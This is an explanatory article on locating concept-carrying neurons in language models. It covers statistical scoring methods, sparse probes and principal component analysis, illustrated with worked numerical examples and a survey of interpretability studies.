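# Finding the neurons that carry a concept with principal component analysis and statistical profiling

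## Neurons, concepts and what it means for one to carry the other

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, some of which vary with recognisable properties of the input. One may be high whenever a text is in French, another wherever a line of code opens a loop. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, look for where such properties show up inside a network. They commonly run the network on inputs with and without a property and pick out the neurons whose outputs differ most between the two groups. Some score each neuron separately with a statistic, which gives a statistical profile of the layer. Others use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most, and check which neurons have the largest weights in those directions.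 Both methods produce a ranked list of neurons, which people commonly take to be the ones that "carry" the concept. But "carry" can mean several things, and evidence that a neuron carries a concept in one sense often doesn't show that it does in another.

### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for each token's position, called the *residual stream*. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back. As *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each position separately, and they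 contain the neurons.

Leaving aside normalisation and constant terms, an MLP block does the following to the residual vector x:

a = σ(W_in x)

x_new = x + W_out a

Each row of W_in belongs to one *neuron*. The neuron multiplies the entries of x by its input weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function σ. The single number that comes out is the neuron's *activation* at that position. The matching column of W_out fixes what the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, which stand at (2, 1), the block has three neurons, and σ is the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero:

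| Neuron | Input weights | Weighted sum | Activation | Output weights | Adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 2 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 1) |

The contributions sum to (−1, 2), so the stream leaves the block at (1, 3). In a real model, the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of coordinates, and each MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.

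Many recent models use a gated block, in which the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through the nonlinearity. This product can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired only when its activation is positive. This convention fits the simple block above better than the gated one.

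Researchers also use the word "neuron" in different ways. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022) apply it to any single output dimension of any component, so the output of one layer of the language model BERT has 768 neurons. Most recent work on transformers uses it only for the hidden units of MLP blocks. *Unit* is the safer word for a coordinate of any kind, including those of the residual stream.

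### Why a single neuron might mean something

A vector by itself gives no reason to care about its individual coordinates, because other axes would describe the same point equally well. Elhage and colleagues point out that this applies to the residual stream, since rotating the stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In the example, a rotation of about 37 degrees takes the stream from (2, 1) to (1, 2). It takes the input weights of neuron A from (1, −1) to (1.4, −0.2), those of B to (−1.4, 0.2) and those of C to (−0.2, 1.1). The weighted sums are still 1, −1 and 2.

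The same trick fails on the neurons. The weighted sums of A and B are (1, −1), and rotating them by the same angle gives (1.4, −0.2). The rectifier turns this into (1.4, 0), and rotating back gives (1.12, −0.84), whereas the original network had (1, 0). The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the result depends on the choice of axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes that the architecture singles out a *privileged basis*. They argue that a privileged basis encourages meaningful properties to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

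In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report an experiment suggesting that the incentive has an effect. They measured how few units Llama 3.1 8B needs to keep preferring the correct singular or plural verb when all other units are held at their average values. They tested the activations of MLP neurons and, separately, the coordinates of the MLP output, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. The model needed about a hundred times fewer neuron activations than output coordinates. They hypothesize that this is because only the activations have a privileged basis.

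Residual coordinates are not wholly arbitrary either. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer. These extremes vanished when they applied a random rotation, which would have made no difference if the model had spread its features over random directions. After ruling out normalisation and rounding error, they tentatively attributed the pattern to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, support this explanation with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated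 back afterwards. Plain gradient descent would produce the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam would produce a different one.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched single axes between the residual streams of twelve language models. The average correlation on new sentences was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that held for every pair. Single axes also followed linguistic labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, slightly better than rotated ones did, by 0.02 to 0.05. A rotation optimised for the purpose beat the original axes by a much larger margin. The original axes' small advantage over random rotations conflicts mildly with *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account that places privileged axes in the MLP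 and attention branches and none in the residual stream. In a search for a concept, ranking MLP neurons therefore has a basis in the architecture, while ranking residual coordinates relies on what looks like a side effect of training.

### A concept is whatever the labels separate

There is no agreed definition of a concept. Sajjad and colleagues loosely describe one as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as ending in "-ed" or naming a city. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "features" for properties of the input that most people would recognise. In practice, a researcher defines the concept by assembling a positive set of inputs that have the property and a negative set that do not. The concept being tested is whatever distinguishes the two sets.

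It follows that the negative set does half the defining. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with the concept "politician". If all the inputs are people's names, some of politicians and some not, a neuron for political matters in general will look just like a neuron for politicians. If the negative inputs are random words, a neuron for people of any kind will look like one too, because few random words name a person. Three imaginary neurons show the pattern:

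| The neuron responds to | Negatives: names of other people | Negatives: random words | Negatives: other names and political phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| politicians | separates the sets | separates the sets | separates the sets |
| anything political | separates the sets | separates the sets | fails on the phrases |
| any person | fails | separates the sets | fails on the names |

Even the mixed set in the last column rules out only the alternatives its author thought of. If the politicians are household names and the other people are obscure, a neuron that responds to fame passes every test.

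Researchers who work on code can control this more tightly. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, studies Python constructs such as the for loop. The positive prompts use the word "for" to begin a loop, while the negative prompts use it elsewhere, such as in a comment or string, within similar code. A neuron that responds only to the word therefore does not stand out in the comparison. Wilam also stresses that a neuron's activation varies with everything else in the prompt, including variable names, nesting and length, so its response to a concept is a distribution over a population of inputs that the researcher chose.

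Another ambiguity arises when the concept is a property of a whole passage, such as being written in French. One might look for neurons that carry it by averaging each neuron's activation over every token of a passage, but Gurnee and colleagues note that this average does not distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns.

### Prediction, use and selectivity

Saying that a neuron carries a concept can mean that its activation *predicts* whether the concept is present, that the model *uses* the neuron when its behaviour depends on the concept, or that the neuron is *selective*, responding only to that concept. Philosophers draw part of this distinction too. Harding's criteria for representation, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets them out, require that a pattern of activity contain information about a property, that the system use this information for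 its task, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property. These criteria do not require selectivity, so a neuron might well represent a concept while also serving other functions.

The easiest claim to support is that a neuron predicts a concept. This takes labelled inputs, preferably ones that weren't used to choose the neuron, and a measure of how well its activation separates inputs with the concept from those without it. Good prediction can still mislead about the neuron's role. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the neurons of a language model for 1,500 two-word phrases and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.988. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive input scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) Yet the text that activated the chosen neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase. The two findings are compatible because specific phrases are rare.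 If a phrase occurs once in a million positions and 1.2 percent of ordinary positions outrank it, then for each occurrence about 12,000 other positions activate the neuron more strongly.

To test whether a model uses the information in a neuron, one has to change the neuron's activation while the model runs and observe the effect on the output, because a neuron may hold information that nothing later in the model depends on. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several disciplines speak of representation, argues that information may not count as a representation at all if no other part of the system receives it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found mismatches between prediction and use in both directions. In the final layer, a *probe* (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) recovered the count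 with high accuracy from the positions showing the objects, but swapping in activations from another image there no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a similar mismatch for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The features closest to the probe's direction were not reliably the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

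However, intervening on a neuron does not establish which concept it represents. Sajjad and colleagues observe that methods that rank neurons by their importance to a prediction do not identify the concept those neurons have learned. If removing a neuron disrupts verb agreement, the neuron might respond to plural nouns, or it might provide something the model needs to process any sentence.

Selectivity is the hardest of the three to establish because it is a claim about all the inputs nobody has tried. Testing it requires a broad sample of ordinary inputs, well beyond the positive and negative sets. Gurnee and colleagues use the errors of a one-neuron classifier as a clue to what the neuron represents. If the classifier catches nearly every positive input but also labels many negatives as positive, the neuron either responds to several things or represents a broader concept than the label.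 If it has few false positives but misses many positive inputs, the neuron probably represents a narrower concept, such as French nouns rather than French in general. They still conclude that it isn't yet possible to say firmly that a neuron has a single meaning.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps somewhat with the others. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in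 each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

If one corner of the pentagon lies on the first axis, the first coordinate is 1 when that corner's feature is present, 0.31 for either neighbouring feature, and −0.81 for either of the two features on the far side. This interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together and a rectifier removes the negative values. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

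Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are stored across two neurons at 45 degrees to each, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. With or without superposition, a concept can be clear as a direction across many neurons but blurred in each one. A ranked list would then show the neurons that contribute most to the concept, but none that represents it alone. A polysemantic neuron can still be meaningful. As de Varda and colleagues point out, it may respond to many things and still favour one property more than a random mixture of units would. How often real neurons are polysemantic has to be measured.

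### Early history

The search for meaningful neurons is older than the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on networks whose hidden units encoded interpretable properties, and to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. In the mid-2010s Andrej Karpathy and others inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Two 2017 papers became standard references. In one, Alec Radford and colleagues described a single "sentiment neuron" in a network trained on product reviews. The other, *Network Dissection* by David Bau and colleagues, matched units of image networks to labelled visual concepts. In 2019 Fahim Dalvi and colleagues automated the search in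 language networks by ranking neurons according to their weights in a probe, and later studies reported neurons for grammatical number, particular languages and individual facts. Interest declined as evidence accumulated that neurons had mixed meanings. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of these descriptions predicted the neuron's activations with a score of 0.8 or better. Much of the field moved on to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. In 2026 Arora and colleagues and Shabalin and Piotrowski argued for returning to neurons.

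## How labelled inputs become a ranked list of neurons

To rank neurons, a researcher has to decide which inputs to contrast, which number to record for each neuron on each input, how to score the neurons, where to cut off the list, and how to check the result on inputs not used in the ranking.

The choice of score matters a good deal. Suppose three neurons give these activations on five positive and five negative inputs:

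| | Positive inputs | Negative inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0, 4, 20, 2, 14 | 1, 9, 3, 12, 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Neuron 3 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 varies widely on both sets. Neuron 2 always activates weakly, but its lowest activation on a positive input (0.8) is twice its highest on a negative one (0.4). Neuron 3 responds strongly to a single positive input and to nothing else. Only neuron 2 separates the sets cleanly, yet the difference of means and the first principal component both rank it last.

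### Building the two sets

A negative set is most useful when it contains near misses. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) uses sets of positive and negative sentences for 1,641 word meanings, with 100 to 1,000 sentences in each set. For 1,344 of the meanings, the negative sentences lack the word. For the other 297, they contain the same word with a different meaning. For example, if the positive sentences use "note" to mean a reminder, the negative ones use it to mean a musical sound. A neuron that responds to the word regardless of its meaning can't separate these sentences, though it can separate sentences with the word from sentences without it. In the language model RoBERTa-large, nearly every concept of the first kind had a neuron that scored above 0.90 on the paper's measure, while the best scores for the second kind varied widely.

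Gurnee and colleagues used near misses as negative examples for compound words such as "social security". They took 2,000 short texts that ended in the compound, 4,000 in which something else followed the first word, and 4,000 in which something else preceded the second. A neuron that responds to "security" regardless of what precedes it therefore produces many false positives. For verb tense, they used only other verbs as negative examples. For facts about people, they used each name at most three times, so that a neuron could not score well by responding to one famous person.

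When there are several labels, researchers often take each in turn as the positive class and pool the rest as negatives. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) did this with the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, 12 for each of five traits. The negatives for extraversion were the 48 statements about the other four traits. This design excludes neurons that respond to personality statements in general.

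### One number for each neuron and input

A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so the researcher must choose one position or combine activations from several. Gurnee and colleagues read the last word of a compound. For people's names, they read only the surname, because a first name reveals attributes such as gender. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put each text into a template about how much of the concept it contains and read the last token before the model's answer. In one test of how happy a scenario is, the last token worked well in middle and later layers, and the word "happiness" in the template worked well in middle layers.

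The alternative is to pool each neuron's activations over tokens. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 9, 0 on one four-token sentence and 2, 2, 2, 2 on another. The maximum puts the first sentence far ahead (9 against 2), the average makes them nearly equal (2.25 against 2), and the last token reverses their order (0 against 2). Suau and colleagues use the maximum to get one number per neuron for sentences of any length. But the maximum tends to be higher in longer sentences, because the neuron has more chances to fire strongly. If the positive sentences are longer than the negative ones, many neurons will seem to favour the concept. Gurnee and colleagues use the average when the label belongs to a whole passage. For computer code, they leave out the first 50 tokens, which often hold licence text and other boilerplate.

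Studies also differ in what they record. Gurnee and colleagues take the value after the nonlinearity, since this is what the block's output weights multiply. Harada and Hamada take the weighted sum before the nonlinearity. With a rectifier, the two values differ only on inputs for which the neuron is off, where the value after the nonlinearity is always zero but the weighted sum can still rank the inputs. Suau and colleagues score the outputs of four linear layers in every block, which gives 414,720 units in GPT-2 large. Fewer than half of these are in the expanding layer of the MLP, where the neurons are.

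### Scores based on averages and spread

The three example neurons receive the following scores, which the rest of the section explains:

| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Standardised difference | 0.4 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| t statistic | 0.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| F statistic | 0.4 | 64 | 1.0 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average precision | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
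| Entropy of firing rates (low means selective) | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0 |
| Loading on the first principal component | 0.98 | 0.004 | −0.18 |

The simplest score is the *difference of means*. If m⁺ and m⁻ are a neuron's average activations on the positive and negative sets, the score is

D = m⁺ − m⁻

Researchers who also want neurons that fall silent when the concept appears rank by the absolute value. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call this ranking Probeless, because it requires no trained classifier. For an attribute with more than two values, such as grammatical case, they add up the absolute differences between all pairs of class averages:

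r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over pairs of labels z and z′

Here q(z) is the unit's average activation on words with label z. The calculation takes only averaging and sorting, so it is fast even for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Its drawback is that it depends on each neuron's scale. Neuron 1 comes first in the example because its activations are large, although the gap of 3 between its averages is small next to its swings from 0 to 20. Neuron 3 comes second on the strength of one input. The *standardised difference* corrects for scale by dividing by the neuron's typical spread within each set:

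d = (m⁺ − m⁻) / s

s² = [(n⁺ − 1)s⁺² + (n⁻ − 1)s⁻²] / (n⁺ + n⁻ − 2)

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the sizes of the sets, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the standard deviations within them. For neuron 1, s is 7.1 and d is 0.4. For neuron 2, s is only 0.16, so a gap of 0.8 amounts to five standard deviations. (Some studies divide by the neuron's spread on ordinary text instead.)

The *t statistic* measures how large the gap is compared with the error one would expect from samples of this size:

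t = d × √[n⁺n⁻ / (n⁺ + n⁻)]

In the example, the square root is 1.58. The *F statistic*, from the analysis of variance, extends the idea to any number of classes k and inputs n. It compares the variation between class averages (SSB, the sum of squares between groups) with the variation inside the classes (SSW):

F = [SSB / (k − 1)] / [SSW / (n − k)]

With two classes, F equals t², so d, t and F rank neurons in the same order, apart from the sign, as long as all neurons are scored on the same inputs. Unlike d, however, t and F grow with the amount of data, so a neuron can have a large value and still be a poor detector. With 10,000 inputs in each set, a standardised difference of only 0.1 gives a t of 7, which is very strong evidence that the averages differ. Yet if the activations are bell-shaped, a random positive input activates the neuron more strongly than a random negative one only 53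 percent of the time.

### Scores based on the order of the inputs

The *AUROC* disregards the size of the activations and looks only at their order. It compares every positive input with every negative one, counting 1 if the positive input has the higher activation, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and averages the results:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (n⁺n⁻)

The example has 25 comparisons. Neuron 1 has 15 wins and one tie, which gives 0.62. Neuron 2 has 25 wins, which gives 1. Neuron 3 has five wins, all from its one active input, and 20 ties between zeros, which gives 0.60. A neuron that responds to everything except the concept scores near 0, so researchers who want to include such neurons rank neurons by how far their scores are from 0.5.

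*Average precision* also uses only the order, but it gives more weight to the top of the list. One sorts the inputs from highest activation to lowest, stops at each positive input, notes what share of the inputs so far are positive, and averages these shares:

AP = (1/n⁺) × Σ precision at each positive input

For neuron 1, the order begins 20, 14, 12, 9, 4. The first two are positive, the next two negative and the fifth positive, so the first three shares are 1, 1 and 3/5. The average over all five positives is 0.73. (Where activations tie, the usual method admits all the tied inputs at once.)

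Average precision depends on the proportion of positives, and a useless neuron tends to score close to that proportion. Repeating every negative input ten times would leave neuron 1's AUROC at 0.62 but lower its average precision from 0.73 to 0.47. This dependence makes average precision informative for rare concepts, where false alarms outnumber true cases even when the false-alarm rate is low. It also makes scores hard to compare between concepts whose sets have different proportions of positives.

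Suau and colleagues use average precision to define *expert units*. They treat every unit as a ready-made classifier whose output is the unit's maximum activation in a sentence. A unit is an expert for a concept if its average precision for that concept reaches a threshold, and the model has "acquired" the concept if it has at least one expert. At a threshold of 0.95, RoBERTa-large had a median of seven experts per concept of the first kind, out of 221,184 units. How strict a threshold is depends on the share of positive sentences, which could range from 9 to 91 percent because each set held 100 to 1,000 sentences. At 91 percent, a unit with no relation to the concept would already score about 0.91.

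### Information and firing rates

All the scores so far assume that a relevant neuron is consistently higher, or consistently lower, on positive inputs. A neuron could also have middling activations on the positives and extreme ones, high or low, on the negatives. Its AUROC might then be 0.5. *Mutual information* picks up any such dependence. It measures how much the activation a reduces uncertainty about the label y:

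I = Σ_y ∫ p(a, y) log [p(a, y) / (p(a)p(y))] da

When the sets are the same size and logarithms are base 2, the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the label ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Neuron 2 has 1 bit because its activation determines the label. Neuron 3 has only 0.11 bits because it is inactive on nine of the ten inputs, and its inactivity gives almost no information about the label.

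Mutual information is difficult to estimate, as neuron 1 shows. Treating each distinct activation as its own category gives 0.8 bits, because eight of the neuron's ten activations occur only once and so "predict" their label perfectly. That figure would not hold for new data. Estimating mutual information requires assuming that nearby activations behave alike. Gurnee and colleagues use a method based on the distances between neighbouring data points, which took about a hundred times as long as comparing averages.

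For human languages, many researchers use *language activation probability entropy*, or LAPE, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. It uses neither the size nor the order of activations, only how often a neuron fires in each language. The calculation has three steps:

p_k = share of tokens in language k on which the activation exceeds zero

p′_k = p_k / (sum of p over all languages)

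LAPE = −Σ p′_k log p′_k

Entropy is highest when a neuron fires equally often in every language and zero when it fires in only one. Suppose a neuron fires on 60 percent of French tokens and on 5 percent of tokens in each of six other languages. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.9, gives 0.67 for French and 0.056 for each of the others. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.23, compared with a maximum of 1.95 for seven languages.

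A neuron that fires on 0.6 percent of French tokens and 0.05 percent of the others has the same score, because the division removes the overall rate. Tang and colleagues therefore add an activity threshold. They pool the firing rates of all neurons in all languages, find the 95th percentile, and require a neuron to exceed it in at least one language. In LLaMA-2 70B, the threshold was 0.515, so a chosen neuron had to fire on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that neurons that are hardly ever active would otherwise get a low entropy trivially. If we treat the positive and negative sets of the example as two languages, neuron 3 fires on one input in five in the first and never in the second. Its entropy is therefore 0, the lowest possible, even though it misses most of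 the positive inputs.

LAPE ignores how strongly a neuron fires, so it can miss neurons like neuron 2 in the example. Neuron 2 fires on all the positive inputs and four of the five negative ones, so its entropy is 0.687, just below the maximum of 0.693, even though its activations separate the sets completely. Tang and colleagues tried a variant that used average activations instead of firing rates, but it was less successful at isolating single languages. In gated models such as LLaMA-2, they check only the factor that passes through the nonlinearity, so a neuron can count as active while its output is negative or close to zero.

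A neuron counts as "language-specific" for every language in which it passes the activity threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared by several languages still qualify if their entropy is low enough. About a quarter of the neurons that Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese belonged to both. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same score but calls the neurons "language-associated", which is a more accurate description of what the score measures.

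### Weights of a probe

Scoring neurons one at a time ignores how they work together. The eight best neurons might all respond to the same thing, in which case the last seven add little to the first. A probe avoids this by weighing all neurons jointly. For activations a_i and labels y_i of +1 or −1, a logistic probe with an L1 penalty looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ_i log[1 + exp(−y_i(w·a_i + b))] + λ Σ_j |w_j|

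The first term is small when the probe predicts the labels well. The second grows in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to exactly zero if λ is large. The score of neuron j is |w_j|.

A stricter version allows at most k nonzero weights. Finding the best set of k neurons is hard because there are so many possible sets. Antverg and Belinkov note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all cases efficiently. Gurnee and colleagues use two methods to address this. In *adaptive thresholding*, they train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain on these, and repeat until k remain. In *optimal sparse probing*, they run an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set, though it often reached the one-minute time limit before finishing.

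A neuron can get a large joint weight even if it has no relation to the concept by itself. Suppose neuron A's activation is the concept plus some noise, and neuron B's is the same noise alone. Subtracting B from A recovers the concept perfectly, so the probe gives B a large negative weight, even though B's difference of means is zero. Weights also depend on scale, because doubling all of a neuron's activations halves the weight needed for the same effect.

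Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on more than 100 properties in seven models. For each method, they trained a classifier on the chosen neurons and measured its *F1* on held-out data. F1 combines precision P (the share of flagged inputs that are positive) and recall R (the share of positive inputs that the classifier flags) as 2PR/(P + R).

| Method of choosing neurons | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds |
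|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Probe with L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The simple scores do as well as any other method when picking a single neuron. The probes do slightly better when picking eight, as one would expect if they avoid neurons that duplicate each other.

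However, the methods agree partly because they were all applied to neurons preselected by difference of means. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means in each layer, and only 50 for optimal sparse probing. This step could have removed a neuron like number 2 in the example, whose difference is small but very consistent, before the other methods scored it. The comparison therefore shows that scores that take more computation add little after this preselection, but not how much they would add without it.

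### Where to cut the list

Every score yields a ranking of all the neurons, and nothing in the ranking itself marks where the concept's neurons end. The cut-offs in use vary enormously:

| Study | Score | Neurons or units kept |
|---|---|---|
| Suau and colleagues | Average precision | All above a threshold, or the top 50 for changing a model's output |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Several | 1 to 8 in the comparison above |
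| Tang and colleagues | LAPE | Lowest 1 percent, with an activity threshold |
| *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* | LAPE | Lowest 5 percent, with an activity threshold |
| Harada and Hamada | Average precision | Top 1,000, top 10 percent or top 30 percent, depending on the analysis |

Fifty units are 0.012 percent of the units in GPT-2 large. At the other extreme, a list containing 30 percent of a model's neurons can hardly identify a small group dedicated to one concept.

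Suau and colleagues set their threshold by looking for the value at which the number of concepts a model had acquired best predicted its results on standard language benchmarks. This gave 0.997 for ordinary meanings and 0.985 for meanings tested against the same word in another meaning. These values suit comparisons of whole models, but a unit that scores 0.99 may still carry the concept. For their own charts, the researchers went back to 0.95 because the other thresholds were too restrictive.

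A single cut-off can also produce lists of very different lengths. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons, but only 836 of them were for English, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the six other languages. They suggest that English needs fewer specific neurons because it dominates the model. The score may also lower the English count, because a neuron that serves English and also fires for other languages has high entropy and drops out. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English, and they warn that it depends heavily on its thresholds. To make the lists comparable, they selected about 400 neurons for each language, but this assigns neurons to every language whether or not the model treats it separately.

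### Checking on held-out inputs

The best of many thousands of scores is partly a matter of luck, so a fair estimate requires inputs that did not help to choose the neuron. The questionnaire study gives an idea of the scale of the problem. For a neuron unrelated to the labels, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

√[(n⁺ + n⁻ + 1) / (12n⁺n⁻)]

With 12 positive and 48 negative statements, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to the concept has a standard deviation of 0.09. Llama 3 8B, the main model in the study, has 458,752 MLP neurons. If they were all independent noise, about a thousand would still have an AUROC above 0.77, so a list of the top 1,000 would look convincing even if no neuron had anything to do with extraversion. Real neurons are not independent, so the exact number is unpredictable, but the remedy is still to use more inputs or a separate test set.

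The choice of layer can also inflate the result. Gurnee and colleagues report held-out scores for the best layer in each case, and they choose that layer by its held-out score, so luck raises the reported scores a little. The same applies to their random neurons, so this affects the comparison between methods less than the absolute scores.

Antverg and Belinkov point out that when researchers judge a ranking by training a classifier on its top neurons, a good result may reflect the classifier more than the ranking. In tests on multilingual BERT, one type of classifier sometimes did better with neurons in random order, or even with the worst neurons first, than another type did with its own ranking. Comparing rankings fairly therefore requires testing them all with the same classifier. Still, each classifier nearly always did better with a ranking's top neurons than with its bottom ones, so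 the rankings did contain information.

### Principal component analysis step by step

All the scores above use the labels to rank the neurons. Principal component analysis, in its basic form, does not. Given the activations of d neurons on n inputs, it goes as follows:

1. Centre the data by subtracting each neuron's average over all inputs. Call the resulting table X, with one row per input and one column per neuron.
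2. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / (n − 1). Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and its other entries show how strongly each pair of neurons varies together.
3. Find the direction v of length 1 for which the projections Xv have the largest variance, vᵀCv. This is the leading eigenvector of C, the solution of Cv = λv with the largest λ. It is the first principal component, and λ is the variance along it.
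4. Read the entries of v, the *loadings*. Their squares add up to 1.
5. Rank the neurons by the absolute size of their loadings and keep the largest.

Each further component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same line.

For the three example neurons, with all ten inputs pooled and each column of the table above read as one input, the covariance matrix is

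| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 47.6 | 0.28 | −7.2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Neuron 3 | −7.2 | 0.44 | 10.0 |

Neuron 1 has by far the largest variance, so the first component mostly follows it, with loadings of 0.98, 0.004 and −0.18 on the three neurons. This component accounts for 85 percent of the total variance, but projecting the inputs onto it separates the two sets with an AUROC of only 0.60. Neuron 2 dominates the third and last component, which accounts for 0.3 percent of the variance and which few researchers would look at. If every neuron is first rescaled to the same variance, the first component's loadings become −0.49, 0.46 and 0.74, so neuron 3 ranks first and neuron 2 still ranks last. The method finds what varies most, which is the concept only if the concept accounts for much of the variation.

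Running the analysis on the positive inputs alone finds the main way in which examples of the concept differ from one another. With five politicians as positives, the first component might run from living to dead or from famous to obscure. Subtracting the positives' average removes whatever they all have in common. In the example, the loadings are 0.95, −0.01 and −0.31. Neuron 2's loading is close to zero because its activations on the positives are nearly constant.

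### Principal components of paired differences

Researchers direct the analysis towards a concept by applying it to differences between inputs. Zou and colleagues popularised this approach under the name *representation engineering*. They arrange the inputs in pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them, and subtract one vector of activations from the other in each pair. They then normalise each difference and take the first principal component of the results as the concept's "reading vector". If the two inputs in a pair differ only in the concept, the subtraction cancels out everything they share.

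The signs of the differences need care. If every difference is positive minus negative, their average is the difference of means, and centring the data removes it. In the example, centring would subtract 3, 0.8 and 2 from the three neurons' differences. Neuron 2's differences, when one pairs the inputs in the order listed, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. After centring, they would be 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.4, with almost nothing left of its consistent preference for the positives. The solution is to reverse some of the pairs. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, write the differences as

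v_i = b_i(a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

where each b_i is +1 or −1 at random. The average is then close to zero, and a consistent difference shows up as variance, half of it on each side. When Zou and colleagues compare a model's activations under two contrasting instructions, such as to be honest and to be dishonest, they alternate the signs for the same effect.

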